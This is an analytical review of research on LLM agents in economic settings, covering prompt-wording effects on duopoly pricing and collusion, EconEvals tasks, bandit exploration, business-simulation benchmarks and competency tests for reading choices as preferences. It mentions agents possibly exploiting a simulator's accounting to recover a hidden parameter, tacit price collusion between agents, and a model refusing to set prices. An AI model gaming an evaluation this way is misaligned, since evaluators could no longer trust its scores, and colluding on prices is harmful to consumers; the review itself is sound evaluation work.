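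The undercutting opening might have worked by teaching the agent something new. To check this, the researchers gave fresh agents one opening or the other, with no market history, and asked whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more. The agents said yes in all 20 trials with each opening. Missing knowledge therefore doesn't explain the difference, though the agents may not have used what they knew. Similarly, in Akata and colleagues' coordination game, GPT-4 predicted the other player's moves correctly but ignored its predictions when choosing its own.

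The openings differ in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which phrase mattered. An auction experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of a single reminder. Two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same amount to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. If one bids less than the item is worth, the other can profit by bidding slightly more, so in equilibrium both bid the full value and earn nothing.

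One prompt reminded the agents that lower bids mean lower payments and higher profits when they win, and the other reminded them that higher bids win more often. Both facts are obvious from the rules. Over 12 runs for each prompt, agents earned an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value per round with the reminder about payments and 0.6 per cent with the reminder about winning. Neither reminder mentions the other bidder, so an evaluator who removed only explicit references to rivals would leave both in.

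The experiment with rewound duopoly runs gives more direct evidence about strategic ideas. Planting sentences about avoiding price wars raised the next price by 0.039, while planting sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038.

Replacing the plans erased what the agent had written before, and the experimenters also wiped its insights file. Erasure alone could have changed the price, but the price moved in opposite directions in the two versions even though the experimenters erased the same files in both. The planted sentences must therefore have had their own effect.

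The results for the two openings suggest what the erasure did:

| Planted sentence | Profit opening | Undercutting opening |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.050 | −0.025 |
| Difference | 0.070 | 0.083 |

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer conclude that the profit opening already inclines agents to avoid price wars, so a planted sentence has less effect. But the gap between the two kinds of sentence is similar for both openings, so the sentences may also have been about equally powerful in each. In that case, wiping the old plans would have removed plans that each opening had encouraged, lowering prices a little with the profit opening and raising them a little with the undercutting opening. A control with blank files would help separate these effects.

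One relevant change of wording made the agents write quite differently about their competitor but did not noticeably change their prices. It changed the goal in the undercutting opening to maximising profits over many periods while preferring earlier profits to later ones. A rational seller that cares less about the future should be more willing to undercut, yet the average price in 12 runs was 1.685, compared with 1.689 before the change. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars, perhaps because the new wording drew attention to the future.

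### Why a user's name makes little difference

*EconEvals* includes a check that seems to suggest the opposite. Fish and colleagues scored each model by the annual interest rate that best fitted its choices between $100 now and a larger sum later. They then repeated the test on six models, adding a sentence that gave the user one of 36 names.

The names barely affected the scores. Differences between models accounted for 97.9 per cent of the variation in interest rates, and differences between names for 0.31 per cent, no more than chance would produce. One model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, did show a small pattern. Its rate averaged 13.0 per cent with names stereotypically associated with women, 12.3 per cent with names associated with men and 12.0 per cent with no name.

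This is compatible with the pricing results because a user's name is irrelevant to whether to wait for a larger sum, whereas a sentence about price wars is obviously relevant to what to charge, and a sensible decision-maker might reasonably respond to it. The name check shows that irrelevant details have little effect on the score, but deleting a description of the situation may still change the model's behaviour.

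The choice about money is also a single question, while a small effect can build up over a pricing run. In the GPT-4 markets with the profit opening, an agent's price tended to be 0.48 higher when its own previous price had been one unit higher, and 0.10 higher when its competitor's had been. Suppose text directly raised both agents' prices by 0.04 in every period. If those two figures reflect cause and effect, 58 per cent (0.48 + 0.10) of each period's increase would carry over to the next, and prices would end up about 0.04/(1 − 0.58), or 0.10, higher.

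Another difference is that the comparison of openings used a 2023 version of GPT-4, while the name check used much newer models, which may be less sensitive to wording in general. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran GPT-5.2 with only the profit opening, so their results don't show whether the gap between the openings persists in newer models.

### The same payoffs with a different text

Later work has varied the text more systematically. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) studied a pricing duopoly in which two agents with the same instructions set prices in several markets. A separate language model then read the complete records and revised the instructions, and the process repeated for three rounds. Tian prohibited revisions that would turn the instructions into a secret channel between the agents.

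Total profit did not change significantly. But prices became steadier, and after three rounds each agent's profit was closer to its share of the joint maximum than at the start, a difference that was statistically significant, though not strongly so (p = 0.03). The improvement carried over to new markets with different demand. The final instructions included advice on keeping stable discounts and avoiding ties, so the agents received a strategy to follow, which is much more than a change of cue. The experiment shows how much the text can contribute to coordination, but not what effect merely mentioning a competitor would have.

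In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) kept the payoffs fixed and varied how the prompt described the situation. Four small open models played four two-player games, each with two actions labelled A and B. The prompt gave the payoffs but not the name of the game, and presented the choice either in neutral terms or as a business, environmental, social, team or international-relations problem. The agents played ten rounds, and in half of the games they exchanged a one-sentence, non-binding message before each round.

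The main measure was how often an agent switched actions from one round to the next. On average, messages reduced switching from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent. Messages reduced switching in every game and every story for Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3. For Gemma 2 and Falcon 3, messages clearly reduced switching in 23 of 48 combinations of game and story and clearly increased it in five, all in the social or team stories. The payoffs were the same in every story, so the wording must have changed how these models responded to messages. By contrast, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option in their coordination game even when they changed the story.

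Harmony, one of the four games, works as a competency test with the other player left in the text. Choosing A gives a payoff of 5 if the other player also chooses A and 3 if not, while choosing B gives 1 or 0. A is better whatever the other player does, and if both choose it, both get the highest payoff in the game. An agent can therefore choose well without predicting the other player.

Without messages, both Qwen agents switched actions in every round in 591 of 600 Harmony games. There were 100 games per story, so the rate was at least 91 per cent under every story. Alternating earned them an average of 2 or 2.5 points a round, compared with 5 for always choosing A.

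Changing the story did not fix this mistake, but messages reduced Qwen's switching across all four games from 94.4 to about 11 per cent. The model could evidently hold to one action when it read a different text, so inability alone does not explain its failure without messages. An evaluator could test whether the other player's presence in the text contributed to the failure by presenting the same payoffs as a choice whose result depends on the weather.

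## Optimising when conditions drift but nobody responds

A lone seller has to find the best price only once if its customers never change, but has to keep finding it if they do, even with no competitors. *EconEvals* contains both kinds of task.

### Three tasks of 100 periods

Fish and colleagues built benchmarks for procurement, scheduling and pricing. In each benchmark, a single agent makes one decision per period for 100 periods. There are three difficulty levels, with 12 randomly generated instances per level, and every model faces the same instances.

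In procurement, the agent spends a fixed budget on equipment for a company's workers. It sees the deals on offer and their costs, but not how effective each product is. The products fall into $k$ categories. If a plan buys $z_j$ units of product $j$, whose hidden effectiveness is $e_j$, it supports

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Big(\sum_{j\in A_i} e_j z_j\Big)^{1/k}$$

workers, where $A_i$ is the set of products in category $i$. Products in the same category can replace one another, but a plan needs something from every category. With three categories, totals of 8, 8 and 1 support four workers, while totals of 5, 5 and 5 support five. In one sample run, a plan that cost $87.54 supported nobody because it included nothing from the third category. The basic level has 12 products in three categories and the hard level has 100 in ten.

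In scheduling, the agent assigns each worker to one task. Workers rank the tasks, and tasks rank the workers by suitability, but the agent sees neither ranking. After each attempt, it learns of one or more blocking pairs. A blocking pair is a worker and a task that rank each other above their current partners. An assignment is stable if it has no blocking pairs, and at least one stable assignment always exists. The hard level has 50 workers, and the agent learns of up to five blocking pairs at a time.

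In pricing, the agent sells one, four or ten products. It doesn't know the demand function, and customers' sensitivity to prices either changes by a constant amount each period or rises and falls in a cycle.

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Procurement | Workers supported by the agent's best plan ÷ workers supported by the best affordable plan |
| Scheduling | 1 − (blocking pairs in the final assignment ÷ average number in a random assignment) |
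| Pricing | Profit in the last 50 periods ÷ profit from perfect pricing in those periods |

Procurement and scheduling are stationary, so a plan that is optimal in period 3 is still optimal in period 93. An agent that proposes the best purchasing plan once gets full marks, even if its other 99 plans support nobody. In scheduling, the last assignment counts, and the run ends if the agent proposes a stable one. The prompt indicates when the agent has reached its final attempt, so that the agent doesn't waste that attempt on an experiment.

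In the pricing task, a single perfect price earns only about 2% of the score. The agent can experiment freely for 50 periods, but then has to keep setting good prices as the best price changes.

### Results from eight models

Fish and colleagues tested eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025. These are their average scores at the hard level, out of 100:

| Model | Procurement | Scheduling | Pricing |
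|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5 | 75.6 | 90.5 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0 | 45.7 | 62.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.6 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| o4-mini | 60.9 | 19.8 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.5 | 16.1 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 10.9 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 3.2 | 46.7 |

Newer models generally did better. In a linear fit of score against release date, scores rise by 41 points a year for procurement, 50 for scheduling and 18 for pricing. Pricing scores start higher and have less room to rise, because even a mediocre price brings in a good deal of profit. The smaller gain there therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models are slower to learn to handle drift. The procurement and scheduling estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 15 points.

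GPT-4.1 came second in pricing and second to last in scheduling. GPT-5 had the best scheduling score but was level with the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in pricing. Doing well at a stationary task evidently doesn't guarantee doing well at a drifting one, although these tasks differ in many ways besides drift.

Fish and colleagues also ran a simple repair rule on the scheduling task for 100 periods. Whenever the feedback lists blocking pairs, the rule picks one at random and assigns that pair's worker to its task. It scored 100 at the basic level, 98.1 at the medium level and 76.0 at the hard level. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat it at the hard level. The other six models did worse there even though they had access to their full history and the rule uses only the latest feedback.

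That history should have been valuable, because a worker's ranking never changes and what the agent learns about it in period 5 is still true in period 95. The models that most often proposed assignments with blocking pairs they already knew about had the lowest scores. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 discussed preferences equally often in their notes, but the longest rankings GPT-5 worked out averaged 3.3 items, compared with 1.9 for GPT-4.1. A longer ranking lets an agent rule out assignments it hasn't tried.

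### Following a moving price

The clearest evidence on drift comes from the basic pricing level, where each market has a single product. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 96.8 and followed the best price closely in 10 of 12 markets. GPT-5 scored 88.6 and adapted much less.

The demand function explains what an agent has to do to keep up. With one product, sales $q$ and profit $\pi$ are

$$q=100\,\frac{e^{a-p/\alpha}}{1+e^{a-p/\alpha}},\qquad \pi=\Big(\frac{p}{\alpha}-c\Big)q$$

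where $p$ is the price, $c$ is the unit cost and $a$ is the product's quality. The parameter $\alpha$ drifts, and a higher value means that customers put up with higher prices. The price appears in both formulas only as $p/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ falls by 10 per cent, the best price therefore falls by 10 per cent too, while sales and profit at the best price stay the same. An agent that has found the best price once can follow it by keeping its sales constant. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did this in one market, where it raised its price by 0.03 a period to keep selling 38.27 units.

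Fish and colleagues print enough records from another market to reconstruct it. In that market, $\alpha$ starts at 5.93 and falls by about 0.0135 a period. By our calculation, the best price falls from 18.60 to 14.41 over the run, while the best possible profit stays at 41.67.

GPT-5 found the early peak quickly, earning 41.65 at a price of 18.49 on attempt 6. By attempt 82 it had detected that sales at the same prices had fallen, but it searched only in tiny steps around its recent prices and settled on 17.24, when the best price was 15.13. Gemini 3 Pro Preview estimated that the best price was falling by about 0.04 per attempt. It chose 14.50 for attempt 98, when the best price was 14.46.

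Two results in GPT-5's notes show how its search went wrong. It earned 40.09 at a price of 17.25 on attempt 73, and 39.54 at 17.22 on attempt 80. It recognised that conditions had changed in between, but still concluded that prices below about 17.20 would probably earn less. The lower price was slightly better, because 17.25 would have earned only 39.49 on attempt 80. Seven periods of drift had reduced earnings by about 0.60, while the price cut had added only about 0.05.

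Small price steps around a known peak work well in a stationary market, because any change in profit must come from the change in price. In a drifting market, drift between two tests can change profit more than a small price step does. A larger step would have given a clear result. Cutting the price by a dollar on attempt 80 would have raised profit by about 1.56, while drift reduced it by less than 0.10 per period.

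When demand follows a cycle, a result from one full cycle ago can be more useful than one from the previous period, if the agent keeps track of the cycle's stages. In one market, GPT-5 found that a price of about 12.68 earned 27.6 in some periods and about 20 in others. It suspected noise or a cycle, but went back to 12.69 because that price had once earned the most. Gemini 3 Pro Preview identified a ten-period cycle in several markets and numbered its stages. It also noticed that demand at one stage on the way down matched demand at another on the way up, so it could reuse a price that had worked at the matching stage.

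Some of the difficulty may come from the instructions, which are the same as in the solo test and don't mention that the market changes. An agent could reasonably assume that there is one best price to find. Telling the agent about the drift would separate agents that fail to notice a change from those that notice it but can't follow it. Judging from its notes, GPT-5 seems to belong at least partly in the second group.

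### What a pricing score hides

On attempt 82, GPT-5's price was 14 per cent too high, but it still earned 94 per cent of the best possible profit. A seller that charged 18.49 throughout, without tracking any changes, would have scored about 89 in this market.

A fixed price does worse when conditions cycle. Suppose $\alpha$ had instead swung 37.5 per cent above and below its starting value. A swing of that size is in the middle of the range that Fish and colleagues used. A seller that kept the best price for the starting value would have scored about 78. An average in the high 80s is therefore only modest evidence that an agent follows drift. Reporting the score of the best fixed price in each market would make the benchmark easier to interpret, as the repair rule does for scheduling.

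The records also reveal more than the benchmark's design intends. On the first attempt in the reconstructed market, an agent sold 24.76 units at a price of 20 and a cost of 1.72. Its profit should have been about 453, but the record shows 40.92, because the simulator divides the price by $\alpha$ before subtracting the cost. An agent that worked this out could calculate the supposedly hidden parameter from a single record:

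$$\alpha=\frac{p}{\pi/q+c}$$

This gives 5.93 for the first attempt and 5.92 for the second. Gemini 3 Pro Preview noticed the mismatch in one market, but attributed it to hidden costs of about $15 a unit. A more capable agent might score highly by working out how the simulator does its accounting, which wouldn't work with real customers.

### Exploration when the options stand still

An agent must sometimes try options that look worse, because one of them may have become better. Early language models often failed to do this even when the odds of reward stayed the same. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit problem with five buttons, where one button gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent.

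In 5 of 10 runs of 100 rounds with the simplest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the game. A greedy program, which always picks the button with the best average so far, failed this way in 48 per cent of its runs, and a standard bandit algorithm did so in 2 per cent. Running GPT-4 for 500 rounds didn't help, because an agent that has stopped pressing a button can't learn that it was the best.

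Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when the prompt hinted that it should explore, gave the average payout of each button, and reminded it to reason step by step. When given the raw list of results instead, it abandoned the best button in 12 per cent of 40 longer runs, compared with 3 per cent when it had the averages.

Over 100 rounds, the median reward was higher with the simplest prompt than with the successful one, because a model that happened to find the best button early kept choosing it. Judging by reward alone would have favoured the wrong prompt, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead counted how often a model abandoned the best button.

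A model might explore too little because it expects the game to end soon or thinks every attempt counts. Fish and colleagues tested this in procurement with Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one version they told it that it had 100 attempts, and in another they added that only its best plan would count. Neither version consistently increased the share of distinct plans it tried. At the hard level, the share rose from 35 to 52 per cent with both pieces of information, but the average score fell from 35.5 to 11.1, so trying more plans evidently doesn't help an agent that can't learn from the results.

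Agents can also be rigid without losing reward. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 on a bandit with two equally good options, X and Y. The models almost always began with X and tended to stay with whichever option gave early rewards. With one setting, Gemini 2.5 chose X in 61 per cent of trials on average. The standard deviation across runs was 44 percentage points, close to the 49 points expected if every run stuck to a single option. For people, it was 18 points.

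The models earned about as much as an unbiased player would have, because both options gave the same reward. An evaluator who looked only at rewards in this stationary game would have missed the rigidity, which could reduce the models' rewards as soon as one option got worse.

### Exploration when the options change

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared models with people in both kinds of bandit. The stationary one had two options and lasted ten rounds. The drifting one had four options and lasted 300 rounds, and the average reward $\mu$ of each option changed by the rule

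$$\mu_{t+1}=0.9836\,\mu_t+0.0164\times 50+\text{noise}$$

The four averages start at 20, 40, 60 and 80. Apart from the noise, each average's distance from 50 halves every 42 rounds. The average that starts at 80 should therefore be about 56 after 100 rounds, and random movements may well have put another option ahead by then. Unlike the pricing benchmark, this task has no trend or cycle that would let an agent predict which one, so the agent has to keep checking.

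Zhang and colleagues distinguished two ways of doing so. An agent that explores at random occasionally picks a worse-looking option for no particular reason. An agent that uses directed exploration prefers options it is unsure about. They estimated both from a model in which the probability of choosing option $k$ is proportional to

$$e^{\beta\,(Q_k+\phi S_k+\rho R_k)}$$

Here $Q_k$ is the option's estimated value, $S_k$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $R_k$ is 1 if the agent chose the option last time and 0 otherwise. A low $\beta$ means more random choices, a positive $\phi$ means directed exploration, and a positive $\rho$ means a habit of repeating choices. In a drifting environment, the uncertainty about an option grows while the agent ignores it, so an agent with a positive $\phi$ eventually tries it again.

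In the stationary task, reasoning before answering brought the models close to human levels of directed exploration, and o3-mini exceeded them. In the drifting task, reasoning made the models more sensitive to uncertainty, but they still showed almost no directed exploration. They favoured the apparently best option most strongly around round 50, as if rewards were fixed, and only later began to adjust. A standard bandit algorithm designed for fixed rewards did the same.

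People had the lowest regret in the drifting task. Models that answered without reasoning did much worse, but reasoning brought their performance much closer to that of people, especially for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. These models could evidently do fairly well without directed exploration, perhaps because random choices also reveal changes, though less efficiently.

The comparison between the two tasks doesn't isolate the effect of drift, because the drifting task also had more options and lasted 30 times as long. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by extending the stationary task to 300 rounds. Models with advanced reasoning then had about as little regret as the standard algorithm, so length alone doesn't explain the difficulty of the drifting task. Testing four options with fixed rewards would show how much the number of options matters.

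Conditions can also change abruptly. *S1CogBench* (2026) tests small decision models on a bandit in which the better of two options becomes the worse one. One model, Intern, chose the newly better option in 42 per cent of the first five trials after a reversal and in 91.3 per cent of trials 15 to 19. Four other models still chose it in only 43 to 55 per cent of the later trials.

Another model, Minitaur, chose the same option on all 800 trials. The probability it assigned to that option varied between 56 and 93 per cent, but the experimenters always took the likelier option, so its choice never changed. If they had sampled from those probabilities instead, Minitaur would sometimes have tried the other option. Whether an agent appears to explore can therefore depend on how the surrounding software turns its output into an action.

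### Simulated businesses

Several benchmarks from 2026 place agents in longer and more realistic environments that change over time. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an agent runs a simulated startup for 500 days, and most of the leading models in the test struggled. The agent has to adapt to a changing world, plan for the long term, deal with noisy data and coordinate many decisions, so we can't tell from a low score which of these caused the trouble.

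*RetailBench* (2026) identifies three recurring failures among agents that run a shop: they gather incomplete evidence, base decisions on superficial features, and lack a consistent long-term policy. The third failure complicates the lesson from GPT-5's pricing, because an agent that adapts to every fluctuation could do as badly as one that never adapts.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) simulates a year of online retail with 6,886 products. Demand follows a fixed model that includes seasons, promotions and market events, which drift regardless of what the agent does. Customers also react to the agent, because demand depends on the store's reputation, which the agent can improve or damage. The suppliers the agent negotiates with follow deterministic rules.

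The environment's randomness comes from a fixed seed, so an evaluator can replay a run exactly. They can also change one decision, rerun the year and measure how the outcome differs. With enough reruns, they could estimate how much the agent lost by misjudging a season and how much by damaging its own reputation.

*Business Arena* (2026) argues that evaluation should move towards noisy, changing environments with no single verifiable solution. Such environments are closer to real business, but they lack the known optimum that *EconEvals* provides.

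Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a test in which one agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, with the score averaged over five runs. This isn't purely a test of drift, because some of the suppliers are adversarial. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) describes a companion version called Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. Comparing a model's results in the two versions could show how much it gains or loses when rivals respond.

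In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents acted as farmers, roasters and retailers in a simulated coffee supply chain and traded with one another for 90 days. Among more recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. A high income could come from good forecasting, good bargaining or weak trading partners, so the ranking doesn't show which model follows drift best.

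### When the agent causes the trend

An agent can follow a trend perfectly and still do badly against a rival. Suppose a competitor in the pricing duopoly starts at 1.92 and then copies the agent's price from the previous period. If the agent correctly predicts each of the competitor's prices and charges the best response, its own prices will fall from 1.66 towards 1.47, as they do when two firms take turns best-responding.

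Each of these prices maximises profit for its period, so the scoring rule of the drifting benchmark would give the agent full marks. But the competitor's price is falling only because the agent keeps undercutting it. The agent eventually earns 22.3 a period, when it could have earned 33.75 by staying at 1.92. Extrapolating the trend more accurately wouldn't help. The agent would have to consider what the competitor would do if the agent stopped cutting its own price. The pricing benchmark doesn't require this, because $\alpha$ follows the same path whatever the agent charges.

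Tracking changing conditions is still useful against competitors, because an agent that compares profits from different periods, as GPT-5 did, could easily blame its own price for a loss that a competitor caused.

An evaluator could test optimisation under drift and strategic reasoning on the same data by recording a competitor's prices in a live duopoly and replaying them to a fresh agent as a preset schedule. The best price in each period of the replay is easy to calculate, so any shortfall reflects poor tracking or poor optimisation. If the agent does well in the replay but drives prices down in the live market, it probably hasn't accounted for how the competitor reacts to it.

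## Whether a competent agent's choices can be read as preferences

Many business decisions involve two aims that conflict, such as high revenue and equal pay. In *EconEvals*, Fish and colleagues measure how a model balances such aims and call the result its litmus score. Before they read the score as a preference, they give the model a competency test. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that cannot optimise a single clear aim cannot meaningfully trade it off against another.
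2. This agent can optimise each aim on its own.
3. So its trade-off may be read as a choice.

The first premise is plausible. A manager who can't work out which assignment of staff earns the most revenue cannot decide to give up a tenth of it for fairer pay. Any loss of revenue could be an accident.

But the conclusion doesn't follow from these two premises. The first is that an incompetent agent's trade-off means little, but a competent agent's trade-off might also mean little, because the agent might pick one aim at random each time. So the argument also needs the premise that the agent's choices are consistent, which Fish and colleagues measure with a reliability score. They treat competence and consistency as necessary conditions. If an agent meets both, inability and noise don't explain its choices, but other explanations remain.

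### The first competence tests

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) introduced the term "competence test" in *LLM economicus?*. They had nine language models play three games that economists use to study people, and analysed a model's choices in a game only if the model first passed a test for that game.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. To pass, a model had to calculate what each player would receive, and six models did. In the gambling game, a model compared a gamble with a list of guaranteed amounts. To pass, it had to switch only once from rejecting those amounts to accepting them, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did.

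In the waiting game, models chose between $1,000 later and a smaller sum now. To pass, a model had to value the $1,000 less as the wait grew longer, and to prefer some money to none. Three models passed. Four of the others sometimes chose $0 now over money later.

Fish and colleagues argue that the waiting-game test is closer to a test of reliability than of competency, because it checks whether choices are monotonic and minimally rational. A model can pass whether it values $1,000 in a year at $990 or at $10, as long as its other answers fit the same pattern. Apart from the choices involving $0, no answer is wrong by itself. In the ultimatum test, by contrast, the calculations have right answers.

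Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pass their tests without understanding the games, and might be repeating answers from similar studies in its training data. A model could also pass and still choose inconsistently. GPT-4 Turbo passed the gambling test but sometimes acted against its own stated strategy when the gambles involved losses.

### Money now or money later

Fish and colleagues test patience by offering a choice between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year wait, the larger sum ranges from $101 to $120 in one-dollar steps. They ask each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the trials.

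The litmus score is the best-fitting annual interest rate. Someone with a continuously compounded rate $r$ is indifferent between $100 now and $100e^{rT}$ dollars after $T$ years. At 5 per cent, that is $105.13 after one year. A perfectly consistent model would always take the $100 when the later sum is below this amount, and always wait when it is above. If $f(x)$ is the share of times that the model waits for $x$ dollars, and $g_r(x)$ is the 0-or-1 choice of a perfectly consistent model with rate $r$, the reliability score is

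$$1-\frac{1}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}\int_{x_{\min}}^{x_{\max}}\left|f(x)-g_r(x)\right|dx$$

averaged over the four waits. Suppose that over one year a model never waits for $101, always waits for $111, and becomes steadily more likely to wait in between. The best-fitting rate is then 5.8 per cent and the reliability score for that wait is 0.87. Answering at random gives 0.5.

The competency version states the user's interest rate, from 1 to 20 per cent. The questions use sums close to the break-even point, so a model has to calculate fairly precisely. At 5 per cent over five years, the break-even sum is $128.40 and the questions offer $127, $128, $129 and $130. A model that compounded interest once a year would put the break-even at $127.63 and wrongly wait for $128. The 15 models that took this version answered between 94 and 100 per cent of questions correctly.

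Both scores are necessary. For example, a model that always picks the larger sum would have an implied interest rate below 1 per cent and perfect reliability, so it would look extremely patient. But in the competency version it would ignore the stated rate and get only about half the answers right.

A model can score below 1 on reliability without being erratic. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's choices implied a rate of 24.8 per cent for the one-month wait and 9.0 per cent for the five-year wait. Its reliability was at least 0.89 for each wait but 0.84 overall, partly because no single rate fits all four waits. Fish and colleagues suggest that the model may be allowing for the inconvenience of waiting. A fixed inconvenience worth $1 on $100 is equivalent to 12 per cent a year over one month but only 1 per cent over one year.

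It is also unclear whose patience the test measures. In one reply, Gemini 3 Pro Preview took $100 now over $105 in a month because it guessed that, for most users, the burden of waiting would outweigh the extra $5. Ross and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4's attitude to losses shifted differently when it played a person of a given age than when it advised one. The implied rates, from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are therefore best read as how each model chooses for a user it knows nothing about.

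### Revenue or equal pay

The second test runs for 30 periods. In each period, an agent assigns four tasks of different sizes to four workers. A worker's pay equals the size of the task, and the company's revenue is the size multiplied by the worker's productivity, which is 1, 7, 13 or 19. A task of size 215 brings in $4,085 if the most productive worker does it and $215 if the least productive one does, and the worker earns $215 either way.

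The prompt gives the agent two goals, maximising revenue and minimising differences in total pay, without specifying how much each matters. If every worker earns the same $1,800 over the run, the company takes in $72,000. The design implies that an agent pursuing revenue alone could reach about $104,000 on average, with total pay ranging from about $460 for the least productive worker to $3,700 for the most productive.

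The litmus score places the result on a scale from 0 for equal pay to 1 for maximum revenue. The reliability score is one minus the standard deviation of the litmus scores across 18 runs. For the competency score, Fish and colleagues run the task again, once for revenue alone and once for equal pay alone, and average the two results.

The first row of the table is calculated for an imaginary agent that assigns tasks at random. The other rows are results that Fish and colleagues report.

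| Agent | Litmus score | Competency score | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Random assignment and Claude 4 Sonnet have almost the same litmus and reliability scores. Random assignment brings in $72,000 on average, exactly as much as perfectly equal pay, so its scores look like a strong and steady preference for equality. It still leaves a pay gap of about $650, but this barely affects the litmus score because the formula uses revenue and the pay gap in dollars without rescaling them, and revenue varies about ten times as much. Only the competency score distinguishes the two agents, which is good evidence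 for the first premise.

A high competency score is still a modest achievement, because simple rules score about as well as most of the models tested. One rule, which assigns tasks at random for five periods to learn the workers' productivities and then maximises revenue, scored 94 per cent on the revenue goal. Another, which gives the largest tasks to whoever has earned the least so far, scored 97 per cent on the equality goal. Most of the 16 models that Fish and colleagues tested scored between 95 and 98 per cent overall.

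Competence alone isn't enough to read an agent's choices as preferences. Claude 4.1 Opus pursued either goal well when given only that one, but went to extremes when given both, with every run's litmus score below 0.4 or above 0.8. Its average score was 0.19 and its reliability was 0.65, roughly what three runs close to maximum revenue and 15 close to equal pay would produce. The average may therefore describe a compromise that the model didn't make in any run.

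The agent might settle on an interpretation of its instructions early in a run and then follow its own notes. It would then behave consistently within each run, but its choice of goal would vary between runs. An evaluator could still predict that the agent will favour one goal heavily, but not which one.

The reliability score is also hard to interpret because its possible range depends on the average score. Scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.5, so reliability cannot fall much below 0.5. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 0.19, and its reliability was close to the lowest possible for that average, about 0.61. GPT-4.1 had a reliability of 0.99, but its average was 0.00, which leaves almost no room for variation.

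An agent that can pursue each goal separately may still combine them badly, for example by sacrificing revenue without making pay more equal. Fish and colleagues therefore added a second measure of competence, based on the runs in which the agent had both goals. They estimated the trade-off frontier, the set of outcomes where revenue cannot rise without widening the pay gap, and measured how far each outcome fell from it. The frontier was almost a straight line, so an agent could compromise fairly efficiently by pursuing revenue in some periods and equality in others.

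The two measures of competence agreed closely across models, with an $R^2$ of 0.87. But Gemini 1.5 Pro alone accounts for almost nine tenths of the variation in the original competency scores, because the other 15 models all scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The agreement mainly shows that both measures identify the same weak model, and is little evidence of whether they would rank the others in the same order.

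A preference should also help predict what a model does elsewhere. Fish and colleagues compared their results with a study in which Americans rated the political slant of models' answers. Developers whose models favoured equality in the pay test also tended to have models that the raters saw as leaning more Democratic. The comparison covers only four developers, so it is suggestive at best.

### Failure without inability

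A model can fail a competency test for reasons other than inability, as Claude 2.1 did when it refused to set prices. This does not undermine the inference from competent choices to preferences, which applies only to agents that pass. The evaluator can leave the other agents' choices uninterpreted without calling those agents incapable. But if refusals reflect strong preferences, excluding the models that refuse can give a misleading picture of models in general. For instance, an evaluator who drops every model that refuses to raise prices may be left with the models that give the least weight to customers' interests.

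In the pay test, an agent that insisted on equal pay even when told to maximise revenue would score 1 on the equality goal and about 0.69 on the revenue goal, or 0.85 overall. None of the 16 models scored near 0.85 overall, so this kind of refusal probably didn't affect the results. Reporting the two scores separately would make such refusal easier to spot.

### High prices from poor learning

A more serious objection is that an agent that is competent alone and consistent across runs can still make choices that reflect a mistake. The best-studied examples are Q-learning programs that set prices. Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated simple learning programs that traded a storable good, with an application to batteries. The programs reached seemingly collusive outcomes, which Abada and Lambin argue could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophistication.

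Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined the programs that Calvano and co-authors had used in the pricing duopoly. These programs store both firms' last prices, so they can in principle punish a price cut. Calvano and co-authors had argued that the programs do punish price cuts, and that this punishment sustains high prices.

To see which strategies the programs learned, den Boer and colleagues allowed only two prices, 1.47 and 1.92. Each firm then has 16 possible strategies, and three kinds of equilibrium can arise. In one, both firms always charge the low price. The other two involve rewards and punishments. Under "grim trigger", a firm charges the high price only if both firms did so in the previous period. Under "win-stay, lose-shift", it charges the high price if both firms charged the same price, high or low, and the low price otherwise.

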